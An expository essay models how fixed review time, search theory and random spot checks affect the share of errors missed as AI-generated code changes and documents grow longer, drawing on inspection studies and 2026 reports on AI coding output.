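# Error detection in review as AI-produced work gets longer

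## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In review, a person or machine other than the author checks a piece of work, usually before anyone relies on it. Referees review papers, editors review manuscripts, and programmers review each other's code. Reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when the work is longer or they read faster. AI systems now produce long reports and large code changes in minutes, but the people who check them have no more time than before. If review time stays the same, do reviewers miss proportionally more errors in longer AI-produced work?

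Suppose a reviewer has an hour to check a 200-line code change. The next week, the same reviewer has an hour to check a 2,000-line change.

Both changes would normally arrive as pull requests. A pull request is a proposal to change a project's code. It shows the lines the author wants to add and remove, along with a title, a description and a discussion thread. Reviewers comment, the author revises, and eventually someone merges the change, which makes it part of the project. This kind of review descends from formal inspections with prescribed roles and meetings. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the modern version as lighter and asynchronous, with quick feedback from a few reviewers. The 200-line change is ordinary in size, since the median in the paper's set of 1,000 open-source review tasks was 189 changed lines.

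### One hour, two changes

Suppose a reviewer has one hour for each of two code changes, one of 200 lines and one of 2,000. An artifact is whatever is under review, such as a report, a paper or a code change. The hour is the review budget, which is the total time, money or number of checks available for one artifact. The review rate is the length read per hour. To read both changes in full, the reviewer has to speed up from 200 lines an hour to 2,000. The alternative is a spot check, in which the reviewer reads 200 lines of the longer change properly and leaves the other 1,800. This reduces coverage, the share of the artifact checked, to 10%.

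The example below adds errors to the changes. An error is anything the author would have to correct if someone pointed it out, such as a bug, a false statement or a broken step in a proof. The numbers are invented, and the long change appears twice, under different assumptions about how carefully its author worked.

| | 200 lines | 2,000 lines, equally error-prone | 2,000 lines, cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
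| Review rate (lines per hour) | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors present | 4 | 40 | 16 |
| Error density (per 1,000 lines) | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Errors found | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Errors found per 1,000 lines | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 30% | 75% |
| Undetected errors | 1 | 28 | 4 |
| Undetected errors per 1,000 lines | 5 | 14 | 2 |

Error density is the number of errors per unit of length in the author's work, whether or not anyone finds them. The detection rate is the share of those errors that the review finds. It is called yield in studies of industrial inspection and recall in evaluations of AI systems. Undetected errors are the ones the review misses.

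Errors found per line is the misleading measure because it depends on both the reviewer's detection rate and the density of errors in the work. If an artifact has length L, error density d and detection rate r, it contains dL errors. The review finds rdL of them, or r × d per line, and misses (1 − r)dL. The two versions of the long change would produce the same review log, with 12 errors reported in 2,000 lines, although the reviewer missed 28 errors in one and 4 in the other. So when industrial records show fewer defects found per line in larger changes, tired or hurried reviewers could explain it, but so could cleaner code.

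Real review logs are even harder to interpret, because not every review comment identifies an error. Yang and colleagues sampled 8,639 comment threads from open-source pull requests, after excluding comments by bots, comments by the change's own author and very short ones. When they also removed remarks on style, naming, tests and the like, 865 threads about actual bugs remained, or one in ten. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) add in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that automated comments can inflate the apparent effort of a review if nobody separates them from human ones. The number of comments per line is therefore a poor measure of r × d, and an even poorer measure of r.

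### Three readings of "proportionally more"

The easiest claim to defend is that longer work leaves more undetected errors in total. This is close to trivial, because if error density and the detection rate stay the same, work ten times as long leaves ten times as many undetected errors. In the table, the total rises even for the cleaner change, where the reviewer did just as well as before. Testing the claim requires only a count of the errors that remain in each artifact. The total still matters a lot to some readers, since one wrong step can invalidate a proof and an attacker may need only one security hole.

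A stronger claim is that longer work leaves more undetected errors per line. This needs the same count, divided by length. The quantity is (1 − r) × d, so it rises if the reviewer misses more or if the author errs more, and it cannot show which of the two happened. For a team deciding whether to accept one change of 2,000 lines or to ask for ten of 200, it is probably the right figure to look at. In the example the ten small changes would leave 10 undetected errors between them, against 28 or 4 for the big one. (They would also take ten hours to review, so part of any advantage comes from a larger budget.)

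Another possible claim is that review misses a larger share of the errors present, meaning that r falls. In the table, the missed share rises from 25% to 70% for the equally error-prone change and stays the same for the cleaner one. This is the only reading that concerns the reviewer alone, and it is the hardest to test because it requires knowing how many errors were present.

The readings can move in opposite directions. Suppose a 2,000-line change has only 8 errors and the reviewer finds 4. The missed share is 50%, double the short change's 25%, but the change has only 2 undetected errors per 1,000 lines, fewer than the short change had. "Proportionally" could refer to either the per-line figure or the share, so a claim that uses the word without naming a denominator is hard to test. A review log alone is not enough to measure any of the three quantities. Records of bugs found later can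 give a minimum for the total and the per-line figure, but calculating the share requires knowing how many errors the change originally contained.

### How to learn how many errors were present

One way to measure a reviewer's detection rate is to plant errors in a text and count how many the reviewer reports. If the reviewer reports 6 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate for those errors is 30%. The denominator is exact, and the experimenter can isolate the effect of length by planting the same errors in a short and a long version of the same artifact. The experimenter can also use this rate to estimate how many errors the author made. If the reviewer also found 12 of the author's errors, the text probably contained about 12 / 0.3 = 40 of them.

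The estimate depends on planted errors being about as hard to find as natural ones, and there is reason to doubt that they are. People plant the errors they can think of, and many of these are self-contained, like a flipped sign or a wrong date. It is much harder to plant a mistake that comes from misunderstanding the task and runs consistently through the whole piece. If the planted errors are too easy to find, the measured detection rate is too high and the estimate of 40 is too low. Reviewers who suspect a test may also search harder than usual. The experimenter chooses how many errors to plant, so that number doesn't show whether longer work has a higher error density. Error density has to be calculated by dividing the estimated number of the author's own errors by the length, so it also depends on planted and natural errors being similarly hard to find.

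The other way is to wait for missed errors to surface. Errors that the review reported count as finds, errors that testers or users run into later count as misses, and the total is used as an estimate of the errors present. Both the errors and the reviewing are natural, but the total is only a minimum. A bug in code that nobody runs may never surface, and a bug in last month's change has had little time to. If only 8 of the 28 missed errors in the table ever surfaced, the detection rate would appear to be 12 out of 20, or 60%, when it was really 30%. If large changes contain more rarely used code than small ones, the method would make review of large changes look better than it is.

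Somebody also has to trace each late bug back to the change that caused it. Yang and colleagues did this for CRBugBench, their benchmark of whether AI reviewers can find bugs that people have confirmed. They looked at which lines each later fix deleted or altered, then used the project's version history to find the pull request that had last touched those lines. This procedure is noisy, because a pull request that only reorganized a line gets blamed for a bug that was already in it. They had a language model check whether the blamed lines had really introduced the bug in 1,168 attributions, the strongest candidates from each project, and only 736 passed. The pipeline as a whole seems to work reasonably well, since 37 of the 40 bugs that the researchers checked by hand were real defects that a reviewer could have detected from the available context.

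CRBugBench also contains bugs that human reviewers caught before the merge, and the measured detection rate depends on which set of bugs is used. The best AI reviewer in the study, which covered models up to July 2026, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that surfaced afterwards. This gap is not very surprising, because the after-merge set consists entirely of bugs that people had let through. A study that used only the reviewers' own comments as its answer key would have reported the higher figure.

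Both percentages also depend on a limit on comments. They count a bug as found only if it appears among the reviewer's top five comments, on the reasoning that developers will read only so many. Neither percentage is a detection rate for all the errors in a change, because each task has one known bug and nobody knows how many others the change contained. Pooling the findings of many reviewers does not solve this problem. An earlier benchmark combined human comments with AI-written ones that people had validated, and Yang and colleagues object that it cannot measure performance on bugs those models had missed.

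### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

A coding agent is a language model with access to a project's code and the tools to work on it. It takes a task in ordinary language, reads the existing files, writes and edits code, and runs the result. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the AI company uses its own models, agents can also delegate hours of work to other agents. The outcome may be a complete pull request, so a person can get a 2,000-line change by typing a sentence or two, but the effort needed to check that change has not fallen in the same way.

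Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on October 26, ahead of a sale of shares to the public. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial news site, reports two figures from the amended version. Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. At a steady 200 lines an hour, a reviewer who needed one hour to read an engineer's daily code in 2024 would now need more than 45. Lines are a poor measure of useful work, and agents may well write more of them than they need to, but a reviewer still has to read the extra lines.

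Few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic, so it is better evidence of where things may be heading than of the average software firm. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, company economists Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) call human attention the bottleneck for agent output there. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, discusses their estimate of how long employees would need to read what their agents produce in a week. For engineering and research, it is 424 hours at 250 words a minute, far more than the 168 hours in a week. Much of that output is presumably intermediate chatter that nobody needs to review, so in that respect the figure overstates the review load. But 250 words a minute is a pace for reading prose, and checking code is slower.

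*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary of the same research on a Korean programming forum, reports that the share of work spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. In the blog posts and Reddit threads that Agarwal and colleagues collected, programmers disagree about what should happen next. A common complaint is that agents write code faster than people can review it, while others argue that AI reviewers, or the agents themselves, can take over the reviewing. The researchers note that these are opinions, not measurements.

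One result from Anthropic is evidence against the more alarming interpretations. According to the Korean summary, engineers there deleted or reverted agent-written code about as often as code written by people. Like other evidence that relies on waiting to see what happens to the code, this result misses the mistakes engineers don't notice. It also compares code by author rather than by length, so it doesn't show whether a 2,000-line change fares worse than a 200-line one.

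## How undetected errors grow with length when review time is fixed

A small mathematical model gives a rough prediction for the 2,000-line change. Its main formula comes from search theory, a branch of applied mathematics. Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986) traces the field to B. O. Koopman and his colleagues in the US Navy's antisubmarine research group during the Second World War. A typical problem was to calculate an aircraft's chance of finding a submarine in a large area of ocean with limited flying time. A reviewer with one hour to check a long code change has a similar problem, except that there are many errors to find and nobody knows how many.

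### The random-search formula

In *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (1956), Koopman developed general methods for applying probability to detection. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide for rescue planners, has a simpler derivation based on three assumptions. The target stays still and is equally likely to be anywhere in the area. The searcher's path wanders enough that the positions of separate stretches are independent of each other. The searcher always sees a target within a certain distance of the path and never sees one farther away.

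Let x be the total area the searcher sweeps, counting overlaps each time, divided by the size of the search area. If the path is divided into n short pieces, each piece has a chance of x/n of passing over the target and 1 − x/n of missing it. The search misses the target only if every piece does, which has probability (1 − x/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−x), so the chance of detection is 1 − exp(−x). At x = 1, the searcher has swept enough to cover the area exactly once, but finds the target only 63% of the time because the path crosses some places more than once and others never.

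To apply this to review, replace the area with an artifact of length L. If the reviewer does k lines' worth of searching per hour for B hours, then x = kB/L and the detection rate is

r = 1 − exp(−kB/L).

Note that k isn't the reading speed. A reviewer can scroll through 2,000 lines in an hour and still have a k of 300, if most of the code goes by without much scrutiny. (Search theorists call x "coverage", but unlike coverage in review, x can exceed 1.)

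In the early literature, the closest task to reading is looking for a book on a shelf. Morse (1974), who directed the wartime group, gives the same formula in *Search Theory* for the chance of finding one book among N on randomly ordered shelves in t minutes, 1 − exp(−pt/N). He reports that it holds approximately in practice, with p between 100 and 200 books a minute. At 150 a minute, a five-minute search has a 53% chance of success among 1,000 books and a 7% chance among 10,000. Morse adds that false alarms slow the search but don't seem to change its random character. A reviewer also loses time investigating lines that turn out to be fine, so k has to account for this.

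### One hour at four lengths

With error density d, the average number of undetected errors is

U = dL exp(−kB/L).

A longer artifact contains more errors and leaves less of the same hour for reviewing each unit of length. The elasticity of U, the percentage by which U rises when L rises by 1%, measures the combined effect. Taking logarithms gives ln U = ln d + ln L − kB/L. A 1% increase in L adds 1% through the middle term and another kB/L percent through the last one, so the elasticity is 1 + kB/L. This is always above 1, so undetected errors grow more than in proportion to length. When the artifact is so long that the review is negligible, kB/L is close to zero and growth is almost proportional.

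The table uses invented round numbers: 50 errors per 1,000 lines, k = 300 lines per hour and B = 1 hour. The last row is for a different kind of reviewer, who finds at most 15 errors an hour.

| | 200 lines | 400 lines | 1,000 lines | 2,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 78% | 53% | 26% | 14% |
| Errors found | 7.8 | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.9 |
| Undetected errors | 2.2 | 9.4 | 37 | 86 |
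| Undetected errors per 1,000 lines | 11 | 24 | 37 | 43 |
| Elasticity | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| Undetected errors, at most 15 found | 0 | 5 | 35 | 85 |

When review time is fixed, increasing the length from 200 to 2,000 lines leaves 39 times as many undetected errors. The number of undetected errors per 1,000 lines rises faster at shorter lengths. It doubles between 200 and 400 lines but rises by only a sixth between 1,000 and 2,000. It can't exceed 50, because the work contains 50 errors per 1,000 lines.

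A k of 300 looks optimistic against published figures, though this is a very rough check because the figures come from different companies. *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) collects published detection rates for software inspections, which range from 19% to 93%, with many around 60%. A reviewer with a k of 300 would find 60% of errors at about 330 lines an hour. But one development group in the collection reported 7.9 hours of preparation per 1,000 lines of code, or 127 lines an hour. If people working at that pace find 60% of errors, their k is only about 116.

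With a k of 116, the hour of review would leave 5.6 errors in the 200-line change and 94 in the 2,000-line change. Both counts are higher than before, but the ratio between them falls from 39 to 17. A weak review misses many errors even in short work, so the number it misses grows by a smaller factor as the work gets longer.

### A reviewer with a ceiling

The reviewer in the table's last row catches every error in the short change and exactly 15 in each of the others. This could happen if the reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, never rereads a line and never misses an error. It could also happen if each error takes four minutes to confirm and write up. Industrial inspection records show a ceiling of about this size, though the cause can't be identified from the number alone. The cause matters when the work has fewer errors. If error density halved, a reviewer limited by reading speed would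 find only 7.5 errors an hour in a long change, while one limited by the time each error takes could still find 15.

The random searcher finds nearly the same number of errors when the work is very long, because so much of the text is unexamined that the searcher rarely rereads a line. When kB/L is small, 1 − exp(−kB/L) is approximately kB/L, so the number of errors found is about dL × kB/L = dkB, which doesn't depend on length. In the example, dkB is 15, and the random searcher already finds 13.9 errors at 2,000 lines.

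The two curves differ most in the middle. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, a random searcher needs almost twice the effort of a perfect one to find 79% of targets. Koopman wrote that "all actual situations can be regarded as intermediate curves," but according to the Coast Guard guide, a search with a systematic mistake, such as sweeping the wrong patch of ocean, can do worse than either curve. A reviewer who has misunderstood what the code is supposed to do could easily do worse than both curves too.

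The main result doesn't depend on the choice of curve. Undetected errors per line equal the error density d minus the errors found per line, so if d is constant, they rise whenever the errors found per line fall. To prevent that rise when the code is ten times as long, the reviewer would have to find ten times as many errors in the same hour. That is possible if the short change needed far less than an hour to review, but otherwise it seems unlikely.

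### How much time longer work needs

The formula also gives the review time needed to meet a target. To keep the detection rate at r, the reviewer needs B = (L/k) ln(1/(1 − r)) hours, which is proportional to length. To keep the number of undetected errors at U, the reviewer needs B = (L/k) ln(dL/U) hours, which grows faster than length because L also appears inside the logarithm.

| Hours needed | 200 lines | 400 lines | 1,000 lines | 2,000 lines |
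|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find 78% of the errors | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| To leave 2 errors undetected | 1.1 | 3.1 | 10.7 | 26.1 |

Halving the number of undetected errors takes (L/k) ln 2 hours, which is 28 minutes for 200 lines and 4.6 hours for 2,000. The longer change also starts with ten times as many errors, so it takes more halvings to reach the same number.

Whether 26 hours would be worth it depends on what a missed error costs. Ferguson and Hardwick (1989), in *Stopping rules for proofreading*, study a manuscript that is proofread repeatedly, where each reading and each misprint left at the end costs money. If the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events scattered at random, the best plan is to fix the number of readings in advance. Intuitively, this is because the number of misprints found so far doesn't help predict how many remain.

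The same trade-off applies to the code changes. The reviewer finds 15 errors an hour at the start, and the rate then falls as dk exp(−kB/L). If missing an error is as bad as spending another half an hour on review, the reviewer should stop once the rate drops to two an hour. That happens after 1.3 hours for 200 lines and 13.4 hours for 2,000, with 6.7 errors per 1,000 lines left in both cases. So when the harm from each missed error adds to the total independently of the others, review time should be proportional to length. The 26-hour target makes more sense for something like a proof, where even one error is too many.

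Published models of human review disagree about this in a similar way. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) assumes that people must inspect at least a constant fraction of an AI agent's output, so effort grows in proportion to the output's size. Better agents reduce the effort per unit, but the total still grows in proportion to size. In Liang's example, if each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time, so a person has to check in at regular intervals, and the number of checks is proportional to the number of steps. But these checks protect the whole task only if each one catches every error. If people miss some, the misses add up over a longer task, and each check has to be more careful to compensate.

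*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models how people check arguments from a language model and allows for mistakes by the reviewer. The reviewer examines parts of the argument one at a time and accepts its conclusion only if n checks in a row pass. In the paper's example, the review must accept a true conclusion at least 80% of the time and a false one at most 10% of the time. A mistake on any check can lead the reviewer to reject a true conclusion, so each check must be about 94.6% reliable if there are 4 checks and about 97.8% reliable if there are 10, and the extra reliability takes more effort.

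Zhang and colleagues divide a fixed budget of effort equally among the checks in a review. With a budget of 20 units, the longest review guaranteed to meet both targets has 4 checks. With 180 units it has 10, so 2.5 times as many checks take nine times the effort. These numbers depend on an illustrative formula for how effort affects reliability, which the researchers did not fit to data on people. The results are also for the number of checks, so they apply to length only if longer work needs proportionally more checks. But the mechanism is the same as in the 26-hour calculation, where each part has to meet a stricter standard for the whole to meet a fixed one.

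Reviewers seldom get that much extra time. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, analyzed 340 reviews at the telecoms company Lucent and found that an artifact's size had only a limited influence on preparation effort, which rose with size up to a point and then leveled off. This pattern falls between a fixed budget and a proportional one. If review time grows as L to the power b, the elasticity of undetected errors becomes 1 + (1 − b)kB/L, which exceeds 1 whenever b is below 1.

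*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason why review budgets may lag even further behind AI output. In its economic model, computing power makes automation cheaper, while slow feedback and scarce expertise make verification more expensive, so companies have an incentive to deploy unverified work. The argument is weaker where machines can do the checking. Liang notes that automated tests or formal proofs could make human effort depend much less on the size of the output.

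### Changes in density or in the reviewer

The results so far assume that long and short work have the same error density. If density instead varies as L to the power g, with g negative when longer work is cleaner, the elasticity becomes 1 + g + kB/L. The value of g for AI output is a separate empirical question, but the formula shows how much cleaner longer work would have to be to offset weaker review. For undetected errors per line to be no higher at 2,000 lines than at 200, density would have to fall from 50 errors per 1,000 lines to 13. Between 1,000 and 2,000 lines, a fall from 50 to 43 would be enough. When comparing long artifacts, the difference in undetected errors per line therefore depends mostly on how careful the author was, because the reviewer misses most of the errors in both.

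A lower error density doesn't guarantee fewer errors in total. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, AI triples the number of applications a review agency receives, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half. *Flow-by-Flow* also notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, which suggests that k falls as errors become rarer. This would make little difference for the 2,000-line change. If density halved, 43 errors would remain undetected with k at 300, and 45 with k at 200.

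Fatigue can also lower k. Morse writes that it can at times cut the distance at which an observer detects targets to half the optimum. Laitenberger and colleagues suspect that fatigue caused the plateau in preparation effort, though they didn't measure it directly. They judged that a cap on the number of reviewers didn't explain the plateau satisfactorily.

If fatigue depends only on time spent working, it affects an hour on 200 lines and an hour on 2,000 lines equally. It does more harm when reviewers work longer sessions to make up for a longer change. Suppose k starts at 300 and falls by 39% every hour. Even an endless session would then contain only 600 lines' worth of searching, which would find 26% of the errors in the 2,000-line change and miss 74%. The 26 hours in the table are therefore realistic only with breaks or several reviewers.

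Undetected errors grow even faster with length if k falls as the work gets longer, for example because the reviewer has to keep more of the program in mind. Zhang and colleagues include this cognitive load in their model, and show that splitting one large check into smaller ones can help if it reduces the load enough. If k dropped from 300 at 200 lines to 150 at 2,000 lines, the reviewer would find 7.2 errors in the long change, slightly fewer than the 7.8 in the short one. In both earlier models, the number of errors found never falls as the work gets longer. In general, if k is proportional to L to the power −h, the elasticity is 1 + (1 + h)kB/L.

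### If the assumptions are wrong

The simple model's least plausible assumption is that all errors are equally easy to find. In *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, Tierney (1983) criticized a 1982 proofreading model by Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky for assuming this, and warned that the conclusions could be extremely misleading if some misprints are harder to detect than others. In the code example, suppose half of the errors are easy, with a k of 550, and half are hard, with a k of 50, so that the average is still 300. An hour of review now leaves 4.2 errors in the 200-line change instead of 2.2, but 87 in the 2,000-line change, almost the same as before. Undetected errors still grow more than proportionally with length, but they increase 21-fold instead of 39-fold when the change is ten times as long, because the simple model overstated how many errors the review would catch in the shorter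 change.

The time needed for a thorough review changes much more. Leaving only two errors undetected now takes 3.7 hours for 200 lines and 129 hours for 2,000, because almost all of the extra time goes into looking for the hard errors. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) has a similar result for AI systems that search for new discoveries. When a few discoveries are easy and a long tail is hard, the resources needed to make D distinct discoveries grow as D to a power greater than 1. The paper models generating discoveries rather than reviewing work, so this is only an analogy.

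Differences in how hard errors are to find also make reviews look better than they are. *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, a wiki page from the volunteer book-proofreading project Distributed Proofreaders, describes the mathematician George Pólya's formula for estimating how many errors remain after two readers have checked a text. If one reader finds A errors, the other finds B, and they have C in common, the estimate is (A − C)(B − C)/C. According to the page, this estimate is too low when some errors are easier to find than others. Both readers find the easy errors, and that agreement makes it look as if few errors remain. With the easy and hard errors from the example, two reviewers who each spent an hour on the 200-line change would leave 3.1 errors on average, but Pólya's formula applied to their average results would give 0.3.

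The model also assumes that the reviewer spreads attention evenly. If errors could be anywhere, uneven attention leaves more of them undetected. The U.S. Coast Guard describes a random search with enough effort to sweep half an area once. Searchers find the target 39% of the time if they spread that effort over the whole area, but only 31.5% of the time if they concentrate it on one half. Similarly, the reviewer would find 13.9 errors by spreading the hour over all 2,000 lines, but 7.8 by spending it on the first 200.

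Concentrating the search helps when the searcher knows where the target is more likely to be. In another of the guide's examples, the target has a 50% chance of being in the central 36% of the area. A perfect searcher who can sweep half the area raises the chance of success from 50% to 61% by focusing on the middle. A reviewer who knows which files handle passwords or payments has the same kind of advantage.

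The case for spreading attention thinly also depends on the first glance finding more than later ones. That's reasonable for a ship on the ocean or a typo on a page, but much more doubtful for a logic error, which the reviewer may not be able to recognize before understanding the surrounding code. Skimming 2,000 lines could find almost no logic errors, and the model would then underestimate how many go undetected in long work.

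The exponential formula assumes that each look at an error is an independent chance to find it. A methodical reviewer who never reads the same line twice does better than the formula predicts, and comes closer to the perfect sweep, while one who repeatedly misreads a line does worse. For teams, Laitenberger and colleagues calculate that if one reviewer finds a given defect 40% of the time, two independent reviewers will find it 64% of the time, but the second adds less if both tend to miss the same defects. Briand and colleagues likewise multiply the chances that a defect escapes each stage of checking, which is too optimistic if testing tends to miss the same defects as inspection.

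Dependence between errors is less of a problem, because it doesn't change the average number that go undetected. Suppose the ten errors in the 200-line change all came from one misunderstanding, so that the reviewer finds either all of them or none. The average would still be 2.2, but the reviewer would find all ten errors 78% of the time and miss all ten the other 22%. If the errors were independent, the reviewer would find all ten only 8% of the time.

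## What a spot check says about a long document

A reviewer with an hour to spend on a long document can spot-check a few parts instead of reading all of it quickly. If those parts have no errors, the reviewer still has to decide how much to trust the rest. Statisticians developed most of the relevant theory decades ago for factory inspection, and later for election audits.

### The chance of missing every error

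Suppose a document makes n separate claims and f of them are false. A reviewer picks b claims at random, checks each one without ever making a mistake, and passes the document if all b are true. There are C(n, b) ways to choose b claims out of n, and C(n − f, b) of them avoid every false claim. The chance that the flawed document passes is therefore

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b).

Statisticians call this a hypergeometric probability. It applies to draws from a finite batch when nothing goes back into the batch between draws.

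*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives the example of a document with 40 claims, two of them false, and a reviewer who checks five at random. The first claim checked is true with probability 38/40, the second with probability 37/39 if the first was true, and so on. Multiplying the five fractions gives 0.76, so the reviewer misses both false claims about three times in four.

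When a reviewer checks a random b of a document's n claims, each false claim has a b/n chance of being checked. A perfect checker therefore finds, on average, a share of the errors equal to the coverage, b/n. With five checks, that share is 50% for a document of 10 claims and 6% for one of 80. If the number of checks is fixed, the average share of errors missed rises as the document gets longer.

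### What a pass is worth

The false-pass rate doesn't tell a reader how far to trust a document that passed, because clean documents pass too. Bańka and Chudziak therefore calculate the predictive value of a pass, which is the probability that a document has no false claims given that it passed. If p is the probability that it was clean before anyone checked it, Bayes' theorem gives

predictive value = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

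Suppose 100 documents have no false claims and another 100 have two each, and every document is 40 claims long. If a reader checks five claims at random in each document, all 100 clean documents pass, and so do about 76 of the flawed ones. A document that passes has a 57% chance of being clean, compared with 50% before the check.

The proof that this value falls with length is short. Hold b and f fixed and write q as a product of b fractions, one for each check. After j checks, the next fraction is (n − f − j)/(n − j), or 1 − f/(n − j). A larger n makes f/(n − j) smaller, so every fraction rises and q rises with them. The predictive value has q only in its denominator, so it falls. (If the document has fewer than b true claims, the reviewer is bound to hit a false one, and a pass is conclusive.)

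The table gives the formula's results for five checks and p = 0.5.

| | 10 claims | 20 claims | 40 claims | 80 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| False-pass rate, 2 false claims | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Value of a pass, 2 false claims | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Value of a pass, 20% of claims false | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

A pass is good evidence against there being two false claims in the shortest document, but almost no evidence against it in the longest. Its value as evidence against a fifth of the claims being false hardly falls as documents get longer, and levels off at about 0.75. Length weakens spot checks mainly when a document contains only a few errors.

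Bańka and Chudziak tested these predictions on claims from FEVEROUS, a dataset with labels showing whether evidence from texts and tables supports each claim. For each setting, they assembled 1,000 clean and 1,000 flawed documents and simulated 20 spot checks of each. The results differed from the formula by a few thousandths at most, and claims from FEVER, a similar dataset based on text alone, gave the same pattern. This close agreement is expected because the simulation used the dataset's labels to judge claims, so no check could be wrong, and drew the samples at random. The tests confirm the arithmetic but, as the researchers acknowledge, they aren't evidence about documents that an AI system wrote or that people checked.

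In their results, the pass rate rose from 61% for documents with 10 claims to 94% for those with 80, even though half the documents at each length contained false claims. Pass rates can therefore mislead anyone who uses them to judge quality, and an author can get a flawed document through more easily by padding it with true statements. Padding also lowers the number of errors per page, so a reader who cares about that may be better off with the longer version. The predictive value counts any document with a false claim as a failure, which suits a proof better than a background briefing.

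More checks help, but the number needed grows with the document's length. If flawed documents have two false claims, a predictive value of 0.8 requires the reviewer to check 5 claims in a 10-claim document and 40 in an 80-claim document. A predictive value of 0.9 requires 7 and 53 checks, respectively. In long documents q is approximately exp(−bf/n), which has the same form as the random-search formula, so the number of checks must grow in proportion to n to keep q steady.

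Suppose a reader gains V by accepting a clean document and loses L by accepting a flawed one. The reader should accept a document that passes the spot check only if the predictive value is at least L/(V + L). If the loss is twice the gain, this threshold is two-thirds, and five clean checks are enough for a document of 17 claims but not for one of 18.

These calculations use the same starting probability, 0.5, for every length, which is probably generous to long documents. If each claim instead has an independent 2% chance of being false, 82% of 10-claim documents have no false claims, but only 20% of 80-claim documents do. When a reviewer checks five claims and finds no errors, those figures rise to 90% and 22%. The gain comes entirely from the five verified claims. The checks are not evidence about the other claims, because the reviewer already knew the error rate. A spot check is evidence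 about the unread part only if the reviewer was unsure how reliable the author is.

### Estimating an error rate or ruling out a few errors

A reader who checks N randomly chosen claims and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the author's error rate is below about 3/N. This is called the rule of three. If the error rate is e, the chance that all N claims are true is (1 − e)^N, which falls to 5% when N ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) ≈ −e, so e is about 3/N at that point.

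*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have seen no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) applies it to proofreading. If 20 pages have no typos, probably fewer than 15% of pages have one (the exact limit is 14%). With 200 clean pages, the limit falls to 1.5%.

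The upper limit is deliberately cautious, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using such a limit in later decisions can backfire, and recommends starting from existing knowledge of the rate. For a document from a familiar AI system, that would include the system's record on similar work.

The rule doesn't depend on the document's length. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, compare this to looking for black grains in well-mixed sand. If a given fraction of the grains are black, a handful is enough to find one, whether the sand fills a cup or a beach. Three hundred checks that find no errors put the error rate below 1% in a document of 1,000 claims or 100,000, but that still allows up to 8 false claims in the shorter document and nearly 1,000 in the longer one.

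A small sample can estimate an error rate without finding most of the errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automated verifier had accepted 14,274 claims in AI answers about European cardiology guidelines, and experts checked 100 of them (0.7%). They found five errors, including a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. The estimated error rate for all accepted claims was 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. That estimate is useful for deciding whether to deploy the system, but it implies about 452 wrong claims, of which the experts had identified five.

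Factory inspectors have long accepted the same limitation. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) contains plans used in the Bell telephone system for acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests a sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample has few enough defects. One set of plans gives a batch with 5% defective pieces at most about a 10% chance of acceptance. When defects are normally very rare, the inspector tests 37 pieces from a batch of 51 to 100 and 45 from a batch of 1,001 to 2,000. The sample barely grows because the plan controls the percentage of defects rather than their number, and 5% of a 2,000-piece batch is 100 defective pieces. Dodge and Romig wrote that a buyer who relies on sampling gives up assurance about each piece, and that sampling may not be suitable for vital characteristics.

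The next table gives the number of claims a perfect checker must sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and shows how much the reviewer's aim matters.

| | 100 claims | 1,000 claims | 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of claims are false | 45 | 57 | 59 |
| Exactly 5 claims are false | 45 | 450 | 4,507 |

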